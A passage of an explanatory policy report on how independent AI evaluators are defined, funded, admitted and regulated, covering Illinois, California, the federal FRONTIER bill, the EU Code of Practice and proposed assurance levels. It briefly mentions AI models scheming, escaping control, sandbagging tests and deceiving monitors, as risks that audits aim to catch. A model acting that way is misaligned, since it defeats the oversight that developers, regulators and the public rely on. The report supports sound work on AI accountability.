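# Independent AI evaluators: designing a system that holds them to account and leaves room for new methods

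## What third-party evaluators do, and why rules for them involve a trade-off

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's AI model or checks what the company has said about it. The company that built the model (the developer) also runs tests, and it knows the model better than any outsider does. But it earns money by releasing the model, and the users, insurers and governments who rely on its safety claims mostly cannot check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret.

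In autumn 2026, for example, researchers from the non-profit METR studied non-public evidence at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to judge how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. They published their conclusions in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Someone has to decide who may do third-party evaluations and on what terms. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, wrote in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that lower standards might bring in more auditors but make the audits worse, while strict credentials could shrink an already small supply of auditors.

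### The terms

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people in this field use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) interchangeably, and warned that the terms could lose their meaning. Car safety is a familiar example of how they differ.

An evaluation measures what a product does, or how well its safeguards work. For example, a laboratory drives a new car into a barrier and measures the forces on the dummies inside. An audit checks claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion. An inspector might visit the carmaker, compare the cars on the production line with the one the laboratory crashed, read the test records and sign a report on whether the advertised safety rating holds. A certification is a certification body's statement that a product, person or organisation meets a named standard, such as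 a safety standard for cars.

The remaining terms concern the laboratory's own standing:

- Registration puts the laboratory's name on an official list. It may have got there by filling in a form.
- Accreditation means that a recognised body has examined the laboratory's instruments, staff and ties to carmakers, and found it competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. A laboratory with accreditation for frontal impacts may know nothing about battery fires.
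- A licence is official permission without which the laboratory may not run the tests at all.

Lawmakers and journalists do not always keep to these meanings. For example, Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, describes a state bill, SB 813, as a plan to "certify" independent verifiers by 2028. The safest way to classify any such status is by what an organisation may not do without it.

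When METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, outsiders mistook its evaluations for audits. METR rejected that description in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Its staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release decision, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

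Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also distinguishes between producing facts and weighing them. Testing whether a model can carry out a dangerous task produces a fact. When METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it weighed evidence produced by someone else. Shlegeris suspects that the two need quite different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. If he is right, a single certification as a "competent AI evaluator" would mean little, because an organisation could be good at one and not the other.

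### Who does the work at the end of 2026

- Non-profits publish research and risk assessments, and donors pay for most of it. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers (those that build the most capable models). It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers meter and charge for use of their models. Donations can be large: Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from one funder, Coefficient Giving, to that research group.
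- Commercial firms sell evaluations and related products. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own), left its non-profit sponsor in January to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Venture investors are paying for a product arm that begins with tools for monitoring AI agents, and philanthropists still support some of the research. At the large end is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years.
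- Government institutes test models and publish some of what they find, at the taxpayer's expense. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. UK AISI (2026) counts ten members in the international network to which the two countries belong.
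- Certification and accounting firms sell certificates and assurance reports, usually to the company under review. Much of this work concerns how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is a standard for managing AI within a company, and a firm can hold a certificate for it without anyone having measured what its models can do.
- Academics publish papers, benchmarks and testing tools, mostly on grants and university salaries. At a 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that the field had no clear framework for telling which evaluators to trust, and on what.

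Developers still choose which evaluators get the deepest access. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose the four well but gave them less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised in September. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it conceded that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

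Not everyone accepts that these evaluators are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, and found that many of them had ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Although such ties do not show that any particular report was wrong, they leave outsiders unable to rule that out, which is a problem for organisations whose work depends on being trusted.

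### The trade-off

An evaluator is accountable if others can confirm that it is competent and independent, and if it has to answer for its errors. Innovation here means that evaluators can change their methods quickly and newcomers can enter the field. Some rules that help one harm the other.

Free tokens illustrate the trade-off. Stan reports that METR's inquiry into the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 worth of tokens, and that OpenAI paid for them even though its own conduct was part of the inquiry. A legislator could reasonably want to ban such gifts, because an evaluator that depends on them has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But a ban would be harder on small evaluators. The $400,000 is less than 2% of the grant that Epoch AI received in October, but it would be 40% of the budget of a new evaluator with $1 million a year.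 A ban would therefore make evaluators more independent, but it would also mean fewer new ones unless someone else paid for the tokens.

Rules about methods can do similar harm. Requiring every evaluator to run the same official test would make results easy to compare and mistakes easier to catch. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that developers may simply have trained their models to do well on the alignment benchmarks they report. A law that required one of those benchmarks would keep evaluators running a test that might already measure very little. AI's abilities also change quickly. METR's website once listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would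 probably be able to do eventually, but METR has since deleted the item because AI can now do it.

Rules that make it easy to become an evaluator can also weaken independence. Much of the talent in this field works for the developers, as Anthropic told NTIA, so a lenient rule on conflicts of interest lets experienced people leave a developer and start an evaluator at once. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's own standard for independence, AEF-1, is too lenient. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with a grant from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times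 his salary. The example is exaggerated, but each step is the sort of thing that happens in a small field.

To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. That would stop the brother, but it would also temporarily stop an honest engineer who had left a developer to test its models properly.

It is hard to say how many evaluators any of these rules would exclude. NTIA gave no count, and it based its warning on reasoning and public comments, many from interested parties. The nearest thing to evidence came from Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. The Mozilla Foundation told the European Commission in 2023 that few organisations were ready to do those audits and that many of the likely candidates had industry ties.

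There are also rules that serve both aims, and a designer should probably take these first:

- Publishing the evidence. Cotra's argument is that if evaluators explain what they saw and how they analysed it, outside scientists can tell the good ones from the lenient ones, whatever methods they use. NTIA likewise thought openness about methods and goals might be the most important check on quality.
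- Banning rewards that depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include such a ban. It rules out no method, and an honest newcomer loses nothing by it.
- Protecting evaluators from lawsuits and retaliation when they act in good faith. Newcomers, who can least afford lawyers, gain most. Brundage and colleagues would make the protection conditional on following established good practice, which gives evaluators a reason to accept some discipline.

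The first of these conflicts with developers' secrecy. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

### From outsider oversight to the first laws

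In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho argued for an organised profession of AI auditors, before Apollo Research announced itself in 2023. They drew on auditing in other sectors, including pharmaceuticals and aviation, and strongly supported training, standards and accreditation for outside AI auditors. They argued that standards also help auditors, because fear of legal trouble or corporate retaliation can weaken an inquiry and a professional standard can help define when an auditor is liable.

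NTIA quoted that paper with approval in its accountability report of March 2024, but added the worry about supply. The comments it had received differed widely. The American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, wanted AI auditors to have professional licences, ethical standards and outside inspection, all of which are already familiar to its members. The software company Databricks said the field was too immature for any mandatory third-party audits.

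In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan so far. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor verifies directly and how much it takes on the developer's word, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. Auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own methods within it. An accreditation programme would admit them, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, could remove them. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise. Several of them work at organisations that might well do the auditing, namely METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, so some of the people arguing for a private auditing profession may end up belonging to it.

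Legislation followed within the year. In September, California's governor signed legislation establishing a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists California as one of the three.

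### The decisions

Legislators, agencies, standards bodies or funders setting up such a system have eight decisions to make. The order matters somewhat, because they have to decide what evaluators will do before they can judge who is competent to do it.

1. What must the evaluator vouch for: a measurement, the truth of a developer's claim, or the safety of the whole company?
2. Who may do the work? Entry can be open to all, or depend on registration, accreditation or a licence.
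3. How much should a standard fix about the way evaluators run a test, given how soon the test may be out of date?
4. Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays, including for tokens?
5. Can competition and demand from buyers, insurers and governments reward the careful evaluator over the easy one?
6. What may the evaluator see, and what may it publish without the developer's consent?
7. Who checks the evaluators' own work, and what happens to one that gets it wrong?
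8. What will keep new methods and small evaluators in the market once the other rules are in force?

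## Deciding what the evaluator must vouch for

A law that only requires developers to hire an outside evaluator doesn't specify what the evaluator must vouch for. The evaluator could confirm that the developer followed its own safety framework (its published rules for finding and reducing severe risks), judge whether that framework is good enough, or test the model and report the results. These mandates (compliance, adequacy and testing) need different evidence and different people, and a developer can do well under one and badly under another.

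### Compliance, adequacy and testing

To vouch for compliance, an evaluator compares what the developer promised in its framework with what it did. Most of the evidence is in records, such as test logs, minutes of the meeting where a release was approved, and the list of people who can access the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Interviews show whether staff work the way the documents describe. Two competent evaluators should usually agree, because the criteria come from the developer's own framework, but they still have to judge how much a lapse matters. If the developer promised a test before every release and once ran it a day late, an evaluator could report that as a finding or only mention it in a footnote.

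A compliance mandate fails when a developer fully follows a weak framework. Developers write their own frameworks, and a compliance auditor has no authority to object that a danger threshold is too high. A developer may even benefit from being vague. Suppose one developer promises to "test for cyber risks before release" and another promises to run 200 named tests. If the second runs only 190 of them, its auditor must report a deviation, while the first can get a clean report for running ten.

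An adequacy verdict comes closer to what the public wants to know. The evaluator needs the same internal records, plus evidence from outside the company about how attackers behave, what similar models can do and how often similar safeguards have failed. It must then trace the developer's reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a release is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, calls this a holistic review. It tells reviewers to look for mistakes such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. It also concedes that the results vary with the reviewer, and that documents describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it works in practice.

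The larger problem is that nobody has agreed what "good enough" means for AI. US nuclear engineers can compare a reactor's estimated chance of core damage with a target of about 1 in 10,000 a year. AI has no accepted equivalent, so an evaluator's verdict on adequacy may depend as much on its own tolerance for risk as on the developer.

Testing needs the least paperwork. The evaluator needs the right version of the model, a set of tasks, computing power and people who know how to get the best performance out of the system. It must also use judgement to design the test and interpret the score. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are still notoriously hard to build. The Forum notes that a biology test may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead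 of the ability to make a weapon, and that a hacking competition may reward skill at puzzles.

Test results also become outdated as developers change their models, the software around them and the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and expire when those conditions change. Nobody has settled how large a change must be for a finding to expire.

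A model test can also miss risks elsewhere in the company. A model may refuse every dangerous request during testing, but a thief who copies its weights can run it without the safeguards.

### One claim under each mandate

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model on 50 hacking tasks. If the model solves more than 20% of them, the developer must add stronger safeguards before release. A new model solves 8 of the 50, or 16%. The developer announces that the model is below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

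A compliance auditor reads the logs and confirms that the developer ran all 50 tasks before release, that the score was 8, that the right committee approved the decision, and that the tested version was the one released. The auditor therefore reports no problems.

An evaluator with an adequacy mandate asks whether the rule itself makes sense. With only 50 tasks, a score of 16% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 29%, so the developer cannot be confident that the model's true success rate is below 20%. The developer also gave the model only one attempt at each task, but a real attacker can keep trying. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The evaluator concludes that the framework is inadequate. Another evaluator might reply that real targets notice repeated attacks and block them, and neither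 could prove the other wrong.

A testing organisation reruns the 50 tasks with better tools, and the model solves 15, or 30%, which is above the developer's own threshold. The finding applies to this version of the model with these tools, and provides little evidence about the update the developer ships two months later.

All of these reports can be correct at once. Someone who read only the compliance report would think the model was below the threshold. But that report also shows that this developer keeps its promises, which the testers could not have learned from the model. That would be useful to know if the developer tightened its rule next year.

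### What the laws and bills require

Illinois is the first US state to make such audits compulsory. The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without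 human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but the developer chooses the thresholds, so SB 315 has the weakness of any compliance mandate. The audit does cover slightly more than the framework. The auditor checks the Act's whole section on frameworks, which also requires reports on new models and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, that section could bring an auditor quite close to asking whether a statement like the 16% claim is misleading.

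No agency approves the auditors in advance. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but people are still writing them for AI safety frameworks. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. In a signed report, the auditor states whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. According to Levi and colleagues, violations, including failure to have the audit done, carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

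California, by contrast, is regulating evaluators before requiring anyone to hire them. Its governor signed the legislation, which consists of two laws, in September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The first IVO may come later, since the deadline applies only to the criteria. Designation is voluntary, and the law expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses at market rates, and it must report each year on its methods and on changes in its funding. The state can suspend or end its designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

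SB 813 therefore settles very little about what an IVO vouches for. Under the earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified the safety of AI models and applications, and certification would have given developers some protection in court. The final law drops both ideas and makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registration therefore works like a licence that is very easy to get. Registered auditors pay an annual fee and must be independent of the companies they audit. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking such a job for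 12 months after the audit, but the final version does not. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 follows the same definition, a compliance auditor will have to register, but a laboratory that only measures what models can do probably will not. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement.

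The main federal proposal combines two mandates. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers by money earned and spent over the previous three years:

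- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must have a yearly compliance audit, with rules nearly identical to those in Illinois.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It needs the compliance audit and also an IVO's continuing assessment of whether its framework and practices are adequate.

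The spending test changes which companies need an audit. A start-up that has spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years would need one under FRONTIER but not in Illinois. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need one in Illinois but not under FRONTIER. The bill lets the government raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if dangerous models get cheaper to build.

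Unlike the compliance auditor, an IVO would need a federal licence. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find it independent of the AI industry and approve its plan, including its proposed methods. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about any deficiencies, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

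The bill's standard for adequacy is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two IVOs could apply this standard to the same model and reach opposite verdicts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe that year is below 0.2%. An IVO that puts the chance at 0.1% expects $10 billion of harm and passes the model, while one that puts it at 0.4% expects $40 billion and fails it. No existing test can measure such small probabilities for an event that has never happened. The standard would also let a model with twice the benefits carry twice the risk, which the people exposed to the risk might not accept.

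An IVO could not block a release by itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a developer must correct lesser deficiencies. Failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its report could cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation.

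An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce the IVO's findings. An IVO's safest course would therefore be to report every conceivable deficiency, which could make the important ones harder to notice. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove that its wilful misconduct had caused the harm.

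Compliance audits would begin within a year of enactment. The adequacy assessments would begin later, because very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first such licence followed on 1 March 2028, these developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire an IVO. None of these requirements is close to taking effect. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

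Anthropic has circulated a rival proposal among lawmakers, and *Politico* published the leaked draft on 16 October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it very unfavourably with FRONTIER. The draft would also have third parties assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as safe. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. SB 315 leaves some room for this too, because nobody checks an Illinois auditor's competence before it starts work.

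Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on developers' security, loss of containment and the automation of AI research. Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 315, so the Illinois audits might never begin if Congress passed either one early enough. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

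The European Union chose to have evaluators test models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to the developers' own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience in testing models and good information security, but no official body approves them.

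A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers unattractive terms might easily fail to find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

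| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What the evaluator vouches for | How evaluators are admitted | Who pays | Publication | Penalties | Status and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500m yearly revenue | Compliance with the Act's framework and reporting rules | No approval; "demonstrated competence" | Developer | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1m, then up to $3m per violation | Law; audits from January 2028 |
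| California SB 813 | Evaluators that apply to be IVOs | Not fixed; designation shows expertise | Voluntary state designation | Assessed company may, at market rates | State publishes the criteria; IVOs report to it yearly | Loss of designation | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or doing covered AI audits | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compulsory registration | Auditors pay the registry fee | Public registry | Removal; referral to attorney general | Law; from January 2029 |
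| FRONTIER, compliance audit | Over $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending in three years | Compliance with the developer's framework | No approval; "demonstrated competence" | Developer | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1m per violation per day | Bill; within a year of enactment |
| FRONTIER, IVO assessment | Over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn AI spending in three years | Adequacy of framework and practices | Federal licence | Developer | Summary and redacted report, at least every six months | Up to $1m per violation per day | Bill; within a year of the first available IVO |
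| Anthropic's draft | AI developers | Catastrophic risk from models and practices | Self-certification | Developer, presumably | Unclear | Court order needed to block a model | Discussion draft |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Test results for the model | Developer picks a qualified evaluator | Developer, in practice | Summaries where needed | AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | In effect since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

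### How thoroughly the evaluator has to check

An evaluator can carry out any of these mandates thoroughly or superficially. Two Illinois auditors could both report that a developer "substantially complied", one after three weeks of reading documents and the other after months of rerunning tests. To make this difference clear, accountants state whether a report gives "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose.

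| Level | What the developer provides | What the evaluator does | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several model versions through an interface, with some safeguards switched off on request; written statements; key staff to interview | Runs its own tests for a few weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Dangers that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
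| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the system's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Repeats some of the developer's tests and checks decisions, for months | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, relevant staff and safety-related communications | Monitors continuously for years and reviews major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
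| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing; surprise inspections | Several independent teams verify hardware and records | Deliberate cheating, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks |

In the hacking example, an auditor at AAL-1 would largely take the developer's word that the tested model was the one it released. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare statistical signatures of the two models and check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. At AAL-3, the auditor would know whether the developer was internally using a more capable model that never went through the 50 tasks. AAL-4 is for situations in which the report's reader assumes the developer will cheat if it can. One example from Brundage and colleagues is an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

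They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The employee-like access that Anthropic began giving METR in October goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires. But access alone does not establish a level, because the evaluator also has to use it to repeat tests and check decisions.

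They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The smallest developer that FRONTIER would cover spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would be about 0.3% of that. Companies of this size will probably have more trouble finding enough qualified people than paying for the audit.

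The levels are still a proposal, which Brundage and colleagues support with reasoning and comparisons to other industries. They do not measure how many more errors an AAL-2 audit would catch than an AAL-1 audit. Even so, naming a level would improve most of the laws above. SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its task, but does not specify how much of the developer's account the auditor must check independently. If a statute or regulation required every report to state its level, readers could at least tell the three-week audit from the one that took months.

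### Whether every model needs an outside evaluator

The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as a complement to a developer's own work that is helpful "where appropriate", and it would vary their depth with the risk. An outside assessor might confirm a few of the developer's results when a model is far from any danger threshold, and also run tests of its own design when the model is close to one.

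There are good practical reasons for this. Few organisations can do the work, and the Forum points out that repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Exact replication may be impossible because models do not give the same answer every time and some tests depend on company secrets. An evaluator learns more from repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to the threshold. In the example above, a score of 16% is close enough to the 20% threshold to justify repeating the test, whereas a score of 1% hardly would be.

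The weak point is that developers make the selection. The Forum describes them deciding when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, partly according to how close the model is to a threshold. But developers measure that distance with their own tests, which may be flawed. In the example, better tools raised the score from 16% to 30%. A developer that trusted its first score might have asked for a light check or none. The Forum's members also have an obvious interest in keeping the choice for themselves.

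The Forum counts confirming results and testing independently as third-party assessment, but it also counts "supplementation", in which outside experts design tests for the developer's internal use or help out when staff are busy. Supplementation is useful, but it is closer to consulting, and the experts don't vouch for anything. SB 315 will require large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, and a developer could mention supplementation in that summary even if no outsider had endorsed its conclusions.

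A legislator can keep the Forum's idea of matching effort to risk without letting the developer make the selection. Every large developer could have a yearly compliance audit, since that requires the least judgement and ordinary audit firms can do much of it. Independent testing could become compulsory whenever the developer's own score passes half of its danger threshold, or 10% in the example. Spot checks on a random sample of lower scores would discourage developers from running weak tests to stay below that level.

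Adequacy is harder to put into law now because evaluators have no agreed way to estimate the risk, so making a release depend on a pass would be premature. Evaluators could still give reasoned opinions on the largest developers, and a law that uses FRONTIER's formula could require them to publish the probability and cost of catastrophe they assumed. Readers could then see, for example, that one evaluator assumed a probability of 0.1% and another 0.4%, and ask each why.

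## Deciding who may evaluate: open entry, registration, accreditation or licence

Once a legislator has settled what evaluators must vouch for, someone has to decide which organisations are fit to do it. The four possible entry rules, from loosest to strictest, are open entry, registration, accreditation and licensing.

| Entry rule | What an evaluator must show first | Who checks | Cost to a newcomer | What it protects against | How it fails |
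|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Nothing | The client | None | A shortage of evaluators | Clients cannot tell who is competent |
| Registration | Its identity, and usually a declaration of independence | A government agency | A fee and paperwork | Auditors whom nobody can trace or remove | The public mistakes a listing for approval |
| Accreditation | Competence and impartiality for a stated kind of work | An accreditation or professional body | Months of staff time, and usually fees | Incompetence and hidden conflicts of interest | The test measures the wrong skills, or clients ignore the limits of its scope |
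| Licence | Whatever the law lists, sometimes including methods | The government or a body it appoints | The same, plus no income from the work until approval | Unqualified evaluators doing the work at all | Too few evaluators get through, or officials approve the wrong ones |

Most AI evaluators work under open entry. In Illinois and under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer picks the evaluator and no official approves the choice in advance. A new team with a good idea can start right away, but it may struggle to find clients if it has no way to prove its ability. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says in fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients cannot tell from the outside who can do the work, because people with impressive LinkedIn profiles may never have done any of it. Big companies therefore hire one of a few well-known evaluators.

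BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It counted hundreds of British firms offering AI assurance, many of which also develop AI. Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the system. Both could gain from stricter entry, since Brown's company, BABL AI, is already established and BSI sells certificates, but unchecked providers are a real problem for anyone hiring an evaluator for the first time.

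Registration does little to distinguish experienced evaluators from inexperienced ones. Under California's AB 1405, two engineers who have never audited anything could appear on the same list as a firm with ten years' experience. Registration does give the public somewhere to send complaints, and it lets the state remove an evaluator from the list.

Accreditation and licensing can use the same test, but an evaluator that fails it has to stop work only if the law requires a licence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 firms offer AI evaluations and 40 of them are competent. A lenient test passes 90% of the competent firms and 30% of the others, or 36 good firms and 18 bad ones. A client who picks at random from the firms that passed has a 67% chance of getting a good one, up from 40% without the test. A strict test passes 60% of the competent firms and 5% of the others, or 24 good firms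 and 3 bad ones. This raises the client's chance to 89% but rejects 16 competent firms. If accreditation is voluntary, those 16 can still work for clients who know them. A test strict enough to keep out nearly all the bad evaluators will probably reject some good ones too, especially those with unusual methods.

Waiting for approval also costs money. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average, and that many firms gave up because of the cost. If a licence for evaluators took that long, a newcomer that spends $1 million a year would spend $500,000 to $1 million before earning anything from licensed work. A large accounting firm could cover its expenses during the wait with income from its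 other business.

No American evaluator needs a full licence yet. The federal FRONTIER bill would require one for adequacy assessments. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license evaluators, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the commission's work goes to plan.

### How the accreditation chain works

In April 2026 the Australian cybersecurity company Sekuro obtained a certificate for the way it manages AI, as BSI (2026) announced. Several organisations had to do their part first:

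1. International standards bodies wrote the rules. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how a company should manage AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 describes what a firm must be able to do before it certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001.
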